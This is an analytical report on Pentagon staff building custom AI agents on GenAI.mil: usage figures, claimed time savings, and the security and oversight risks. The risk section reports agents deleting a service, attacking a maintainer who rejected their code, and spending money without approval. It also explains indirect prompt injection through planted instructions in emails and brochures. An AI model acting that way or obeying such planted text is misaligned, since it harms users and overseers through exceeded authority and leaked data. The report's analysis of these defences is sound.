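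Neither reading of the figures supports TechRadar's statement that usage was "climbing just as quickly" as the number of agents. Use per agent very likely fell. Most of the 103,000 agents did not exist in the first weeks. If staff built them at a steady rate, there were about 51,500 on an average day, and 220,000 sessions a week works out to 4.3 weekly sessions per agent. By mid-April, there were 1.7 per agent. Even if staff really built 40,000 agents in the first week, the average for the whole period would be about 3.6.

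### A few busy agents and many idle ones

A typical agent may not have had 11 sessions. The official told Breaking Defense that a popular agent may have thousands of sessions a week with thousands of different users, while a niche agent may be used once by one person. Sixty agents with 3,000 sessions each would account for all 180,000 weekly sessions, leaving none for the other 102,940. If only 30 agents were that busy, the rest would share 90,000 sessions, and at least 13,000 agents would go unused each week.

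With 1.1 million sessions in total, at most about 11,000 agents can have had 100 or more, so at least 89% of the 103,000 agents had fewer than 100 sessions in their first weeks. The true share must be higher, because 11,000 agents could have reached 100 only if nobody had used the others.

It is also unclear how many of the 1.1 million "agent sessions" on GenAI.mil were with agents that staff had built, since the figure may include uses of the eight pre-built agents. An agent with thousands of users was probably one of those eight or one that the CDAO had released. If staff had to add colleagues one at a time, as Schaeffer did, sharing an agent with a whole battalion would have been tedious. If half the sessions were with agents from the CDAO or Google, the average number of sessions per staff-built agent would fall from about 11 to about five.

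An agent with few sessions can still be useful. Someone who writes one long readiness report every quarter may save days with an agent they use for only four sessions a year. Another agent could have hundreds of sessions because its answers are poor and people keep starting again. If each automatic run of a scheduled agent counts as a session, one that produces a daily news brief adds seven a week, whether or not anyone reads the brief.

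Only a small share of GenAI.mil's users used agents. Kliger told Nextgov in April that more than 1.3 million people were actively using the platform. Even if a different person had started each of the 180,000 weekly agent sessions, only about one in seven users would have used an agent in a given week. If people who used agents did so three times a week, there were 60,000 of them, fewer than one in twenty users. There was one agent for every 13 users, and some people must have built several, so fewer than 8% of users had built one.

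These people may still have written a large share of the platform's prompts. In his May testimony, Michael said users had written over 65 million prompts in five months, which is about 3 million a week, or only two per user. If a typical session with an agent took five prompts, 180,000 weekly sessions would produce 900,000 prompts, or 30% of the weekly average. With one prompt per session, the share would be 6%. Nobody has published the length of a session, so agents could have been a small or large part of GenAI.mil's use.

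### How people used OpenAI's custom GPTs

The best comparison is with OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. OpenAI introduced them in November 2023. When it opened a store for them the following January, it said users had already created over 3 million (Mah, 2024, *OpenAI Launches GPT Store*). So it was not new in 2026 for large numbers of people to build assistants within weeks of being allowed to. The Pentagon's 103,000 agents came from a much smaller population, whose leaders were pushing it to use AI.

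*GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) covered 334,000 publicly listed GPTs and found that their creation coincided strongly with OpenAI's two major announcements about the store. A burst of building right after a launch, followed by slower growth, would fit that pattern. Google's first-week figure implies the same pattern at the Pentagon, with 40,000 agents built in the first week and about 16,000 a week after that. Stanley's figures instead imply that building slowed after the first two days and picked up again after 18 March.

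Use of the GPTs was extremely uneven. *GPTZoo* (2024) counted 414,720 with no chats and 262,473 with ten, while 5,026 had over a million and another 24 had over five million. The public counter probably rounded its numbers, since a quarter of a million GPTs are unlikely to have had exactly ten chats each. Rounding makes the count for any single GPT unreliable, but it cannot explain a gap between ten and a million. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) compared two stores and found that over 80% of the apps in each had fewer than 100 conversations.

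The Pentagon's minimum of 89% looks similar, but its agents were at most five weeks old, and some were only a day old, so many had not had time to reach 100 sessions. The studies of GPTs make it likely that a large share of the Pentagon's agents went unused after their makers tried them, since both tools let people create an assistant in minutes at no cost per attempt. The studies don't show how large that share was.

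People also had different reasons for building the two kinds of assistant. *GPTs Window Shopping* found that a substantial proportion of the makers who advertised their GPTs on an outside site wanted to send visitors to blogs and paid services. Those GPTs fail if strangers ignore them. A supply clerk's agent would look abandoned by GPT Store standards even if its only intended user opened it every Monday.

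Other employers would make a better comparison, but the figures companies publish about workplace agents tend to cover how many there are rather than how much they are used. In a survey by Google Cloud, which sells such agents, 42% of public sector respondents said their organization had deployed more than ten agents. That category would include both an office with eleven agents and the Pentagon with 103,000. The survey figure also does not measure use, so it cannot show whether 1.7 sessions per agent per week is low for a workplace.

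## What the agents are used for and what time they save, April to August 2026

Most of the custom agents that officials and military units have described handle paperwork, such as drafting reports, preparing contract documents and answering questions about regulations. Officials credit GenAI.mil with large time savings, including a report to Congress that takes five hours instead of 200. But most of their figures are for generative AI in general, and the few claims about agents don't include measured times.

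### Staff papers, finance and images

The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said the most popular agents in April included some for after-action reports and some that drafted staff estimates, which are formal assessments of what an operation would require. A language model can produce a plausible draft of either document because both have a fixed format and officers write them largely from material they already have. A staff estimate also takes judgment, so even if an agent puts the fuel figures under the right heading, the logistics officer still has to decide whether the fuel will last.

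Officials have said little about image agents beyond the launch post's example of turning CUI images into memos. In finance, the closest example from a named person is a workflow by James Coleman, a robotics specialist in the Navy's submarine force. It analyzes a financial report on a unit's enlisted sailors so leaders can spot money problems early. Submarine Force Atlantic (2026) gave him a prize for it in August but did not name the AI platform he used.

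In AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored, Jonathan Hudgins said the agent uses he saw were generally low risk and administrative, with people still reviewing the output. Hudgins is a manager at Google Public Sector and a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserve. Google has an interest in calling its product low risk, but his description fits what the units have said. His colleague Joshua Marcuse said in the same article that such tools might combine imagery and signals intelligence to find a pilot floating in the ocean, but he didn't mention anyone who had done this on GenAI.mil.

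The department is also piloting agents for the paperwork behind authorizations to operate, though these agents may not be on GenAI.mil. CDAO head Cameron Stanley said that an authorization can take up to two years and that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks, according to GovCIO.

*New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a new elective in which 130 students built agents for the units they were about to join. Nearly two-thirds of them had little or no experience using AI in an operational setting. Major Andrew Fletcher took his agent to the 96th Civil Affairs Battalion, where small detachments collect more data than before and need help analyzing it. Hauck does not name the platform the students used, and the instructors wanted them to be able to build agents on any of the military's systems. If the students used GenAI.mil,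 their 130 agents were counted in the platform's total whether or not anyone opened them after graduation.

### Contract documents at Fort Hood

The 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, put three agents into service on 8 April 2026. It built them on GenAI.mil and uses them in contracting for III Armored Corps and its subordinate units, according to *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI streamline contract support* (2026), an article on DVIDS, the military's media service.

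Before the Army signs a contract for a service, someone has to find out which companies could provide it, record the findings in a market research report, and write a performance work statement, which sets out the results the contractor must deliver. Another DVIDS article, on AI in military contracting, described spending weeks on market research and months writing a statement of work as unsustainable.

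One of the brigade's agents guides users through the market research report, another helps them write the performance work statement, and the third reviews the statement. For example, a unit that wants its dining hall cleaned might give the writing agent the building's size and opening hours, which the agent would arrange under the brigade's headings. The review agent might then flag that the statement doesn't define "clean". Without a definition, the Army would have little basis for a complaint if the contractor did a poor job.

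Both the brigade's contract specialists and the units that need the services can use the agents. The brigade has not said who checks the drafts. The contract specialist is the obvious choice, because he or she has to work with the document afterwards. The review agent is useful as an extra check but is a poor substitute for the specialist, because it probably runs on the same model as the writing agent and may miss the same problems.

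DVIDS reported that the agents speed up production of the documents and improve their quality and compliance with regulations, but it gave no figures. The brigade could probably produce some by comparing how long these documents took, and how often reviewers sent them back, before and after 8 April.

Other contracting offices can copy the agents' instructions and adapt them to their own templates and needs. The 905th Contracting Battalion is doing something similar. Copying the instructions avoids having to add colleagues to an agent one at a time, and it also raises the agent count. If ten offices copied all three agents, GenAI.mil would gain 30 agents that do the same three jobs.

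### Questions about regulations

On 23 July, instructors at a workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma showed how to build an agent around a single official document, such as the rules on dress and appearance. According to Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, a supervisor without an agent answers a question about uniforms by paging through a long instruction, and may still interpret it differently from the squadron next door. With the agent, the supervisor types the question and, ideally, gets an answer with its source in seconds.

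The instructors said users remained responsible for verifying the output and commanders kept the authority to decide. If the agent cites the right paragraph when it answers a uniform question, the supervisor can check the answer quickly by reading that paragraph, without having to search for it.

Highland suggests that answers could become consistent across the force, but everyone would have to use the same agent with the current regulation in it. If two squadrons build agents with different instructions, they can get conflicting answers, just as they can from two supervisors. The workshop's other example was the Air Force's fitness standards, which had recently changed. An agent with the old file attached would keep giving the old standards until somebody replaced the file.

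The workshop was a demonstration, and nobody timed the supervisor. Interest was high enough that every seat was taken and latecomers stood along the walls. A Google representative said it was the best attended of the company's in-person workshops for the department. Second Lieutenant Ryland Brown, who runs a budget office on the base, said he had come to learn to use agents and "buy myself some serious time back in the day".

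With a shared library of regulations, people would not have to attach their own copies. The Pentagon already had such a library, GAMECHANGER, a search engine with more than 50,000 defense policy documents. On 26 June the CDAO closed the separate GAMECHANGER application and gave users a test version of its search on GenAI.mil, with the full version due later in the summer. This partly addressed the complaint from December that Gemini used web pages by default when people needed official text. The CDAO did not say whether custom agents could search the collection or only people using Gemini directly. If agents can search it, the uniform agent no longer needs an attached file that goes out of date.

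The CDAO also claimed that people using GenAI.mil had cut the time for many tasks from months to days, but it didn't name any of the tasks. Its statement that research time was often cut "from months down to hours" is about GAMECHANGER, the search engine it was closing, not GenAI.mil.

### The task force at Fort Bragg

When GenAI.mil opened, one of the main complaints was that nobody had told people which parts of their work to use it for. On 20 May 2026 the CDAO announced a GenAI.mil Task Force, which sends technical experts into operational units to work this out with them. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) describes it as a 180-day pilot, which would end in mid-November if it began on the day of the announcement. Its leaders are Army Captain Ryan Hetrick, who previously led AI integration at US Cyber Command, and Air Force Captain Anthony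 McHugh, a former operations research analyst.

By July the task force had members in the 82nd Airborne Division and the headquarters above it, XVIII Airborne Corps, and they had begun putting agents into the units' work at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. According to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), Emil Michael's office wrote on LinkedIn that the members were there to reduce workflows from days to minutes. Collins does not name the workflows or make clear whether "days to minutes" was the task force's aim or something it had already achieved.

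It is also unclear whether "days to minutes" refers to waiting time or working time. A leave request may wait two days in an inbox but need only ten minutes of anyone's attention. An agent that forwards it immediately gets the soldier an answer much sooner but saves the staff ten minutes at most. If two analysts spend two days writing an intelligence summary, an agent that drafts it in minutes could save them most of four working days.

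Units without such help would probably do worse. Hetrick said the task force had finished first of 57 teams at a military software hackathon, so its agents are likely to be much better than those most staff build for themselves.

DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* covers tools that an intelligence battalion in the division built separately from the task force. Any improvement from those tools should not be credited to the task force.

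### The 200-hour report to Congress

In June, Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, how people were using AI at work. He gave the hypothetical example of an employee who has to write an annual report, gives the AI all the papers and asks it for a draft. He said this cut the staff time for the report from 200 hours to five, according to DefenseScoop.

Michael did not name a report, an office or an agent. Loading papers into a chat and asking for a draft doesn't require an agent. The two numbers may come from a real case, since he also said the department does case studies of how people use AI, but they could equally be an illustration.

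The five-hour figure may also leave out part of the job. The employee in his example already has all the papers, but someone preparing a real report often has to get figures from several offices, settle disagreements between them and have senior officials approve the text. If writing took 60 of the 200 hours and AI reduced it to five, the report would still take 145 hours. To save 195 hours, AI would have to replace nearly all the other work too, or that work would have to be very small.

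Jacob Glassman, the deputy assistant secretary, told a similar story in April about a team that owed Congress a report but was too short-staffed to write it. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later they came back with what they called the best report they had written in five years, according to DefenseScoop. Glassman did not identify the report or mention an agent. The team was praising its own work to the senior official who had told them to use the tool. They may still have been right, since they knew the earlier reports and most outsiders would not.

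Reports to Congress are a sensible place to look for savings because there are so many. Congress required 500 from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). If AI saved 195 hours on each, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, about the work of 130 full-time employees. That would matter a great deal to the offices that write the reports, but averaged over 3 million personnel, it is between five and six minutes per person per year.

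### Two more success stories, and how many involve agents

In April, the team of Gavin Kliger, the chief data officer, gave Nextgov two more detailed examples. A user at Navy Recruiting Command took three months, instead of several years, to build an automated database for managing personnel and accounts. The command expected the database to save ten weeks of labor annually, about a fifth of one person's year. The "several years" must be an estimate, since nobody built the database without Gemini for comparison. The database would save the same labor if a programmer had written it by hand. Gemini made it available sooner, or perhaps made it possible at all for an office with no programmer to spare.

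In the other example, a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency used generative AI to draft statements of work, which tell a contractor what to do, in hours instead of weeks. This helped the laboratory get $1 million in last-minute modernization funding. When funding has a deadline, finishing a passable document in time matters more than perfecting it. This example is the more persuasive of the two because it includes a result other than time saved.

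Kliger's team chose both examples from a platform with 1.3 million users. Some of those users would have impressive stories even if the average user saved no time, so the examples show what is possible for some tasks but are weak evidence of the average time saved.

| Task | Claimed saving | Agent or ordinary chat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report to Congress | 200 hours to 5 | Chat, as Michael described it | DefenseScoop |
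| Database at Navy Recruiting Command | Several years to three months | Gemini, with no mention of an agent | Nextgov |
| Statements of work at the Defense Logistics Agency | Weeks to hours | Generative AI, with no mention of an agent | Nextgov |
| Workflows at Fort Bragg | Days to minutes | Agents | Collins |
| Contract documents at Fort Hood | "Faster", with no figure | Agents | DVIDS |
| Policy research | Months to hours | GAMECHANGER before the move | CDAO |
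| Audit of Navy instructors' qualifications | Several hours to minutes | An automated tool on an unnamed platform | Submarine Force Atlantic |

Only the claims from Fort Bragg and Fort Hood are clearly about agents on GenAI.mil. Neither gives a number of hours.

### Fewer staff and a war

Glassman based his argument for the agents on staff losses and a growing workload, not on precise savings. The department had lost many civilian employees through the Deferred Resignation Program, under which federal workers agreed to leave their jobs. "We lost some really, really good people," he said. The war with Iran, then in an uncertain ceasefire, was adding work for most of the department almost every day.

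In a fully staffed office, the alternative to a draft from Gemini is a careful draft by someone who knows the subject. Glassman's team had no such person, so its alternative was a late report or none, and he said he was not going to tell Congress that it would get no report. A fairly good draft can be a large improvement in those circumstances. But staff cuts also remove the experienced people who would notice its flaws, so the offices that most need the drafts may be the least able to check them.

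Collins writes that the Pentagon deployed the 100,000 agents to relieve this workload. Glassman said only that staff had built them, and mentioned the shortage of people as context. Many of the agents may have been unrelated to the shortage.

Officials say staff choose for themselves what to build and what to use it for, but staff were under pressure to use the platform. Glassman said people were "innovating on their own" but also that they were "pressurized to use it", and Hegseth's December memo had told them to use it. There is also evidence of real interest, as Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for training.

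Glassman used GenAI.mil every day and could not remember regretting it. He did not expect everyone to use it daily, because the department employs many mechanics who rarely sit at a computer. He was more interested in gains in efficiency than in the share of staff using the platform.

### The Navy's attempt to measure time saved

Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all of those gains. He compared the problem to working out how much time people had saved by using PCs and Microsoft Word instead of typewriters. His doubt is reasonable for the department as a whole. People with word processors typed faster, but they also revised more and wrote longer documents, so timing their work would not have captured the difference.

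Single tasks are much easier to time, and the Department of the Navy had asked its people to do this in March. Its AI Efficiency Challenge has four steps, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*:

1. Measure how long a routine task takes without AI.
2. Measure how long the same task takes with AI.
3. Check that the result is still good enough.
4. Record the figures in a central Navy portal.

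Joyce Silkworth-Mallory, a senior chief in a helicopter squadron, found several ways to save time in the first week. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, said she had "brought the numbers to prove it", but the article does not include them.

Timing a task with and without AI is much better than asking people afterwards how much time they think they saved. But this is a contest, and the memo promises recognition to those with the greatest measurable savings, according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy*. A sailor who finds that AI makes a task slower has no reason to enter. Someone who hopes to win may unintentionally take longer on the manual version. Anyone who does the task both ways also learns from the first attempt, which makes the second method look faster.

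A unit could avoid most of these problems with a small trial. It might randomly assign 40 award packages, half to people using an agent and half to people working as before, and have a reviewer grade them all without knowing which were which. The recorded time would have to include checking and corrections. The trial would take one office a few weeks, and adding a third group that used ordinary chat would show whether the agent did better than chat.

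The Navy's published success stories are more like award citations. Lieutenant Matthew Dwyer of the Trident Training Facility in Georgia made a tool that checks instructors' qualifications in minutes instead of several hours. Shaele Baker, a resource specialist at the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, used AI to write software for approving purchases on government cards. She told SIGNAL Media that, by her own estimate, her team could now work as if it were 30% larger. Large savings are believable because both built something specific for a job they knew well, but neither account mentions GenAI.mil.

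### Savings in other offices

Figures from outside the Pentagon are mostly smaller. *Overview & Learning Objectives*, part of an online AI course for a military audience, cites a UK government study that found staff with proper support saved 25 minutes a day, or about 5% of an eight-hour day. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Mack Institute, a research center at the Wharton business school, estimates that productivity could rise by up to 17% across military and civilian functions, but nobody has observed this gain.

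These figures are closer to Michael's than they look, because a figure like "200 hours to five" applies to one task, while the British figure covers everything a person does in a day. Saving 195 hours on an annual report is 45 minutes per working day if one person writes the whole report. Most people in the department don't write such a report, and the time they save on a few emails and a memo would bring the average down.

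Hudgins said that administrative tasks take up two to three hours of a service member's day and that generative AI is "chipping away" at them. That figure is the total time spent on those tasks, not the time AI saves, and even an excellent tool would save only part of it.

Time saved by individuals does not always lead to more work done. Rogelberg cites Goldman Sachs analysts who found that AI was saving workers up to an hour a day but that productivity had risen only modestly or not at all, because too few companies had adopted it. She also cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand, and only 9% trusted AI with complex tasks. These figures cover workplaces in general. The Pentagon has pushed AI harder than most employers, but by Michael's numbers only about 43% of its people had used it by June.

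Saving time on a military report may also not help the office that receives it. A report that takes five hours to draft may still wait three weeks for signatures. Fanelli told SIGNAL Media that he wanted people to reinvest the time they saved, but the four steps of the Navy's challenge record only the time. The Navy could therefore learn that a squadron had saved 100 hours without learning how the squadron used them.

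## Risks of staff-built agents and the controls on them, April to autumn 2026

By April 2026, skeptics were citing cases in which agents had deleted software or spent money without permission, though none of these happened on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon relied mainly on the platform's security and on users reading what their agents wrote. An agent's report can do harm if nobody checks it, but the agent saves little time if someone has to rebuild the report from the original notes. The Marine Corps wanted to add a registry showing who had which agents.

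### What the authorization covers

The official who gave Breaking Defense the April agent counts said the IL5 authorization showed that the system "meets rigorous security controls for handling DoW information". Such controls cover things like where the servers keep data, who can log in, and what the system records about its users.

Breaking Defense wrote that the agents have this authorization, but staff built 103,000 of them in less than five weeks, too many for anyone to have assessed individually. Even a ten-minute review of each would have taken about 17,000 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for 86 people, and the CDAO's head has said a formal authorization can take up to two years. The authorization must therefore cover the platform and its tools rather than each agent.

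This is a sensible way to protect data. The sergeant in the earlier example can paste in her range notes because the platform is authorized to hold such unclassified material. But the authorization does not cover whether the ammunition truck really caused the delay, or whether her instructions make such mistakes likely.

The official also said that a framework sets "clear operational boundaries" for the agents, but did not list them. The boundaries may have included the limits Schaeffer ran into in the spring.

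None of the officials who defended the platform in that article mentioned anyone reviewing an agent's instructions before its maker used it. The Department of War had advertised that staff could share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment", which leaves little room for review. The Pentagon may have turned on the commercial product's setting that requires an administrator to approve sharing, but approving a list of recipients doesn't test the agent.

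Robert Malpass, the CDAO's deputy chief for intelligence, credited the department's test and evaluation team at an intelligence symposium, saying it was hard at work on "how to evaluate" whether workflows that use AI are safe and reliable. His wording suggests the team was still developing its methods. He gave no results and did not say whether the team had tested anything made with Agent Designer.

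To test the sergeant's agent properly, the team would need several sets of old range notes and someone who knew what happened on each of those days, so that it could count the false statements in the drafts. The team could not do this for 100,000 agents, but it could for the hundred most popular, which might cover a large share of all use. Their makers would have to test the others, and they know the work better than any tester but mostly have no experience of testing software.

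### Wrong drafts and hurried readers

Errors in a model's draft read as smoothly as the rest, so a reviewer cannot find them by looking for awkward phrasing. Reviewers also tend to read an agent's drafts less closely after approving many good ones, which psychologists call automation bias.

Even careful reviewers miss some errors when there are enough drafts. Suppose each of April's 180,000 weekly sessions produced one draft, one draft in a hundred contained a serious error, and reviewers caught nine in ten of those. They would still approve 180 documents with serious errors each week. These error rates are invented, and the real ones could be much lower or higher.

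The report to Congress, officials' favorite example of saved time, also illustrates this risk. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) pointed out that it is unclear how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of AI-drafted reports. Congress uses these reports to hold the military to account for its spending, and the department had just requested $1.5 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year. If a draft gives the wrong cost for a program, lawmakers may have no other figures to compare it with. Glassman's team may well have checked its report carefully, but it was short-staffed, and skimming would have been understandable.

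The same article, citing the *Small Wars Journal*, reports that service members have used generative AI to write evaluation reports on officers and enlisted leaders, medal citations, and counseling records. The person each document describes has a reason to check it, but probably not for every kind of error. A lieutenant will probably complain if her evaluation leaves out her best work, but she is less likely to object if it credits her with someone else's.

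The main control is human review, which the Marine Corps requires of every user. The rule partly answers the question people were asking in December about who would be blamed for an error, but it does not give anyone more time to do the review.

In June, Emil Michael said there was "risk in everything" and that GenAI.mil had guardrails and clearly written policies. He compared it to a web browser, which people can also use to look for things the department forbids, according to DefenseScoop. The comparison works for deliberate misuse but is less helpful for honest mistakes. A browser does not write the user's report, and someone who finds a false statement on a website can see whose website it is.

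Training might help reviewers find more of the errors, but few users had taken any:

| Month in 2026 | Users so far | Training | Share of users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.2 million | 26,000 had completed it | 2.2% | Engadget |
| June | 1.5 million | 50,000 had signed up | 3.3% | Michael |

The two training figures measure different things. There was still a waiting list in June, so probably well under 50,000 people had finished a course. Later that month, the CDAO reported hundreds of thousands of agents. Even if that meant only 200,000, 50,000 trained people would have had to build an average of four each to account for them all, so many of the people who built agents must have taught themselves.

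A general course on AI may not cover agents. Staff could pre-register for a "specialty Agent Designer course" at one event that Michael and CDAO head Cameron Stanley visited, according to a photo caption in DefenseScoop. The caption does not give the number of places.

### Agents with more access than they need

Breaking Defense described three cases that AI skeptics were citing in April:

- Kiro, an agent at Amazon Web Services, reportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a software service was to delete it and start over. It did not have to ask anyone first, and the service was down for 13 hours.
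- A programmer who looked after a public Python project turned down an agent's proposed change to the code. The agent wrote and posted essays accusing the programmer of "prejudice" against AIs, apparently without anyone telling it to.
- An agent running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes".

The agents in these cases could delete software, publish online or spend money without a person's approval. According to Schaeffer, GenAI.mil's agents could do much less that spring, and his could not send an email. A similar failure on GenAI.mil would have produced a bad document, and a person would have had to act on it or pass it along for it to have any effect.

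By the autumn, at least some military agents had more access. Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps's AI lead, said Marines who could never have built such tools before were now making agents that could collect material from their email. GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI* quotes him as saying, "The agent has access to everything the Marine has access to." The article does not make clear whether these agents ran on GenAI.mil. If they did, the platform had dropped some of the limits Schaeffer found; if they did not, GenAI.mil's authorization did not cover them.

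The usual safeguard is "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent for after-action reports might need to read one folder and write to another. The officer who built it may be able to open ten years of email, the unit's personnel files and the brigade's shared drive. If the agent runs with all the officer's permissions, it can put any of that material into a draft by mistake. If it can also delete files, a badly worded instruction about "old notes" could lead it to delete files the whole brigade uses.

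Will Erb of the software company FileVine argued at the same event as Clark that organizations should treat agents as potential bad actors, because a badly configured agent can do the same damage as a hostile one even if its maker meant no harm. People who have never built software may not notice the problem until it has spread. Erb wanted organizations to set agents' boundaries centrally.

Full central control would make staff wait for technical help again, which Agent Designer was meant to avoid. As a compromise, Google's commercial product lets staff choose among the connections that administrators allow. It can also pause an agent for human approval, which might have prevented the outage at Amazon if the person had read the request before approving it.

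### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any documents as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material to work on. If a document contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker only has to get a document to a place where the agent will read it, and does not need to log in to the agent's network.

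In 2025, the security company Noma found a flaw of this kind in Gemini Enterprise, the commercial product that includes Agent Designer. An attacker could send a company an email, a calendar invitation or a document containing instructions for the model, and nobody at the company had to open it. When an employee later asked about a related subject, Gemini Enterprise could retrieve the item, follow the instructions and send company data to the attacker, while still giving the employee the information they had asked for. Noma reported the flaw to Google in May, and Google confirmed and fixed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*.

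The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), is dated 9 December 2025, the day GenAI.mil opened. It states that the flaw "directly led to harm", but SecurityWeek reported only that attackers could have used it. SecurityWeek's account is more reliable, because its reporter had Google's confirmation and the OECD entry's summary is labelled "AI generated".

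This was not a GenAI.mil incident, and neither account of the flaw mentions the government version of the product. The attack also relied on access to a company's email, calendars and shared documents, which Schaeffer's agent did not have.

Hidden instructions could still distort an answer on GenAI.mil. For example, a contracting office might have an agent summarize brochures from companies that want the Army's business, and one company might hide a line in its brochure telling any AI to rank it first. A specialist who read the brochures would probably find the ranking odd, but someone who read only the summary might not notice anything wrong.

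Google's fix dealt with one flaw, but SecurityWeek notes that researchers regularly demonstrate such attacks on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. It is therefore safer to assume that some hidden instructions will get through and to limit what an agent can do when it follows them. An agent that reads documents from strangers should not be able to send messages without a person's approval.

Clark recommended going back to basic security principles such as zero trust, in which a network checks each request even when it comes from someone already inside. This helps less if a Marine's agent uses the Marine's login, because a request that an attacker planted then looks the same as one from the Marine.

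### CUI in shared agents

GenAI.mil's Impact Level 5 (IL5) authorization allows it to hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), but does not entitle each of its 1.6 million users to read all of it. A contractor's bid and a base's security plan can both be CUI, and few people have a reason to see both.

Staff can accidentally bypass these limits by sharing an agent, because in the commercial product sharing also gives recipients the contents of the attached files. The maker may think of the agent as a tool and forget that it contains documents. The department's launch notice encouraged staff to turn CUI images into memos and to share their agents, so some have very likely done both with the same agent.

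The only evidence that people overshare on GenAI.mil is a set of warnings, none of which cites a documented leak. Tyler Saltsman, an Army veteran whose company EdgeRunner AI builds AI systems for the military, told DefenseScoop in December that people naturally paste in too much, including planning details and internal emails, to get a better answer. His company could benefit from doubts about a rival's product, but several service members and officials had similar worries.

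Sharing an agent was tedious in the spring, which probably limited the problem. If GenAI.mil adds shareable links, an agent could reach a whole headquarters in an afternoon.

An office can keep files in a connected store instead of attaching them to the agent. In the commercial product, each reader's own permissions still apply to files in that store. An office can also share only the text of the instructions, as the contracting offices do, and let recipients add their own files. Both methods are easy, but they depend on the maker knowing that sharing an agent also shares its attached files.

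### Agents whose owners have moved on

Service members change posts every few years, and an agent's maker may be the only person who knows why its instructions contain a particular rule. If the maker leaves without handing the agent over, colleagues can keep using it after its answers become wrong, because the answers were right before and they have no particular reason to doubt them. This could happen with the fitness agent from the Tinker workshop.

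Scheduled agents may be less of a problem if GenAI.mil has the commercial product's 14-day login rule, which would soon stop them. An agent that runs only when people ask it questions can last much longer.

The owner may also keep access that should have ended with the job. An officer who moves from a brigade in Texas to the Pentagon is still a GenAI.mil user. If the officer attached the brigade's roster to an agent, the officer might still be able to use the agent to get information from it.

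A unit could deal with most of this by adding agents to the list of things people hand over when they leave, but it would first have to know which agents it has.

### The Marine Corps's agent registry

Clark wanted a registry that would let the Marine Corps monitor and audit its agents and make sure they follow the rules. He hoped it would reduce the number of agents and help the Corps "track and understand who has what and who's using it". GovCIO Media & Research called the underlying problem "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that people use at work without their employer's knowledge. Clark said the Corps's standards for AI had not changed, but it needed to put more effort into governance to keep up with the growing number of agents.

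He did not list what each entry would contain. Judging by his remarks, it would name at least the agent, its owner and its users, and his concern about access suggests that it should also list what the agent can access. The Corps could then find a departing Marine's agents and reassign them. If each entry also named the documents an agent relies on, the Corps could find every agent that uses the old fitness standards.

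The Pentagon must already hold part of this information for agents on GenAI.mil, because officials could not have counted agents and sessions unless the platform recorded when someone built or used an agent. Those records may not show an agent's purpose, the office it belongs to, or the person now responsible for it. Clark also did not say whether his registry would cover only GenAI.mil. If the registry relies on Marines to register their own agents, it will probably miss the forgotten ones, where it is most needed.

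Clark said that identity needed much more work. If an agent uses a Marine's login to open a file at two in the morning, the log records the Marine as the user. An investigator cannot tell from the log whether the Marine was awake, whether the agent was following its instructions, or whether a hidden instruction had misled it. Mallory Sword Glenn of Okta, which sells identity management software, said that an AI agent can't be sent to jail and that checks on agents are weak because many have no valid, unique identity of their own.

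Agents that start other agents make this harder. Suppose a major asks an agent for a readiness report, that agent asks a second one for maintenance data, and the second one opens a file it should not. To find out what went wrong, the Corps needs a record of which agent took each step and which person it was acting for. A registry can list the agents and their owners, but the network also has to recognize each agent when it makes a request. For that, agents need their own credentials, and other systems have to be changed to accept them.

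Clark said participants in a Marine Corps hackathon would help create the registry and that the Corps could start using it by the end of 2026. The announcement, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Calling Message for Convening of a United States Marine Corps* (2026), scheduled the event for 26 to 30 October at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. It does not mention a registry, though applicants were to choose from a separate list of projects. The schedule has four days, with the last reserved for presentations and judging. The remaining three may be enough to build a working list of agents but are unlikely to be enough to solve the identity problem.

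DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps tees up hackathon featuring GenAI.mil* (2026) reported that one of the event's two tracks was for building agents on GenAI.mil. The Corps was inviting people to make more agents at an event meant to help reduce their number. This makes some sense if a few good agents can replace many poor ones, which would be easier with the products the organizers wanted, ones that people could use across the Corps.

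It is unclear whether the hackathon produced a registry or one is now running. The plan Clark described was for the Marine Corps, so the department's other users would still need their own registries or a common one.

### Dependence on one supplier

In December, a defense official told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil looked like a set of "stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". "Stovepiped" products do not work together. Agent Designer increased this concern because staff were now building their own tools inside one company's product.

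A simple agent is easy to move to another company's software. The sergeant could paste in her half page of instructions and attach the template again. An agent with several sub-agents, a schedule and a list of 200 users would take much longer to move, and its owner would have to retest it because another model may follow the same instructions differently.

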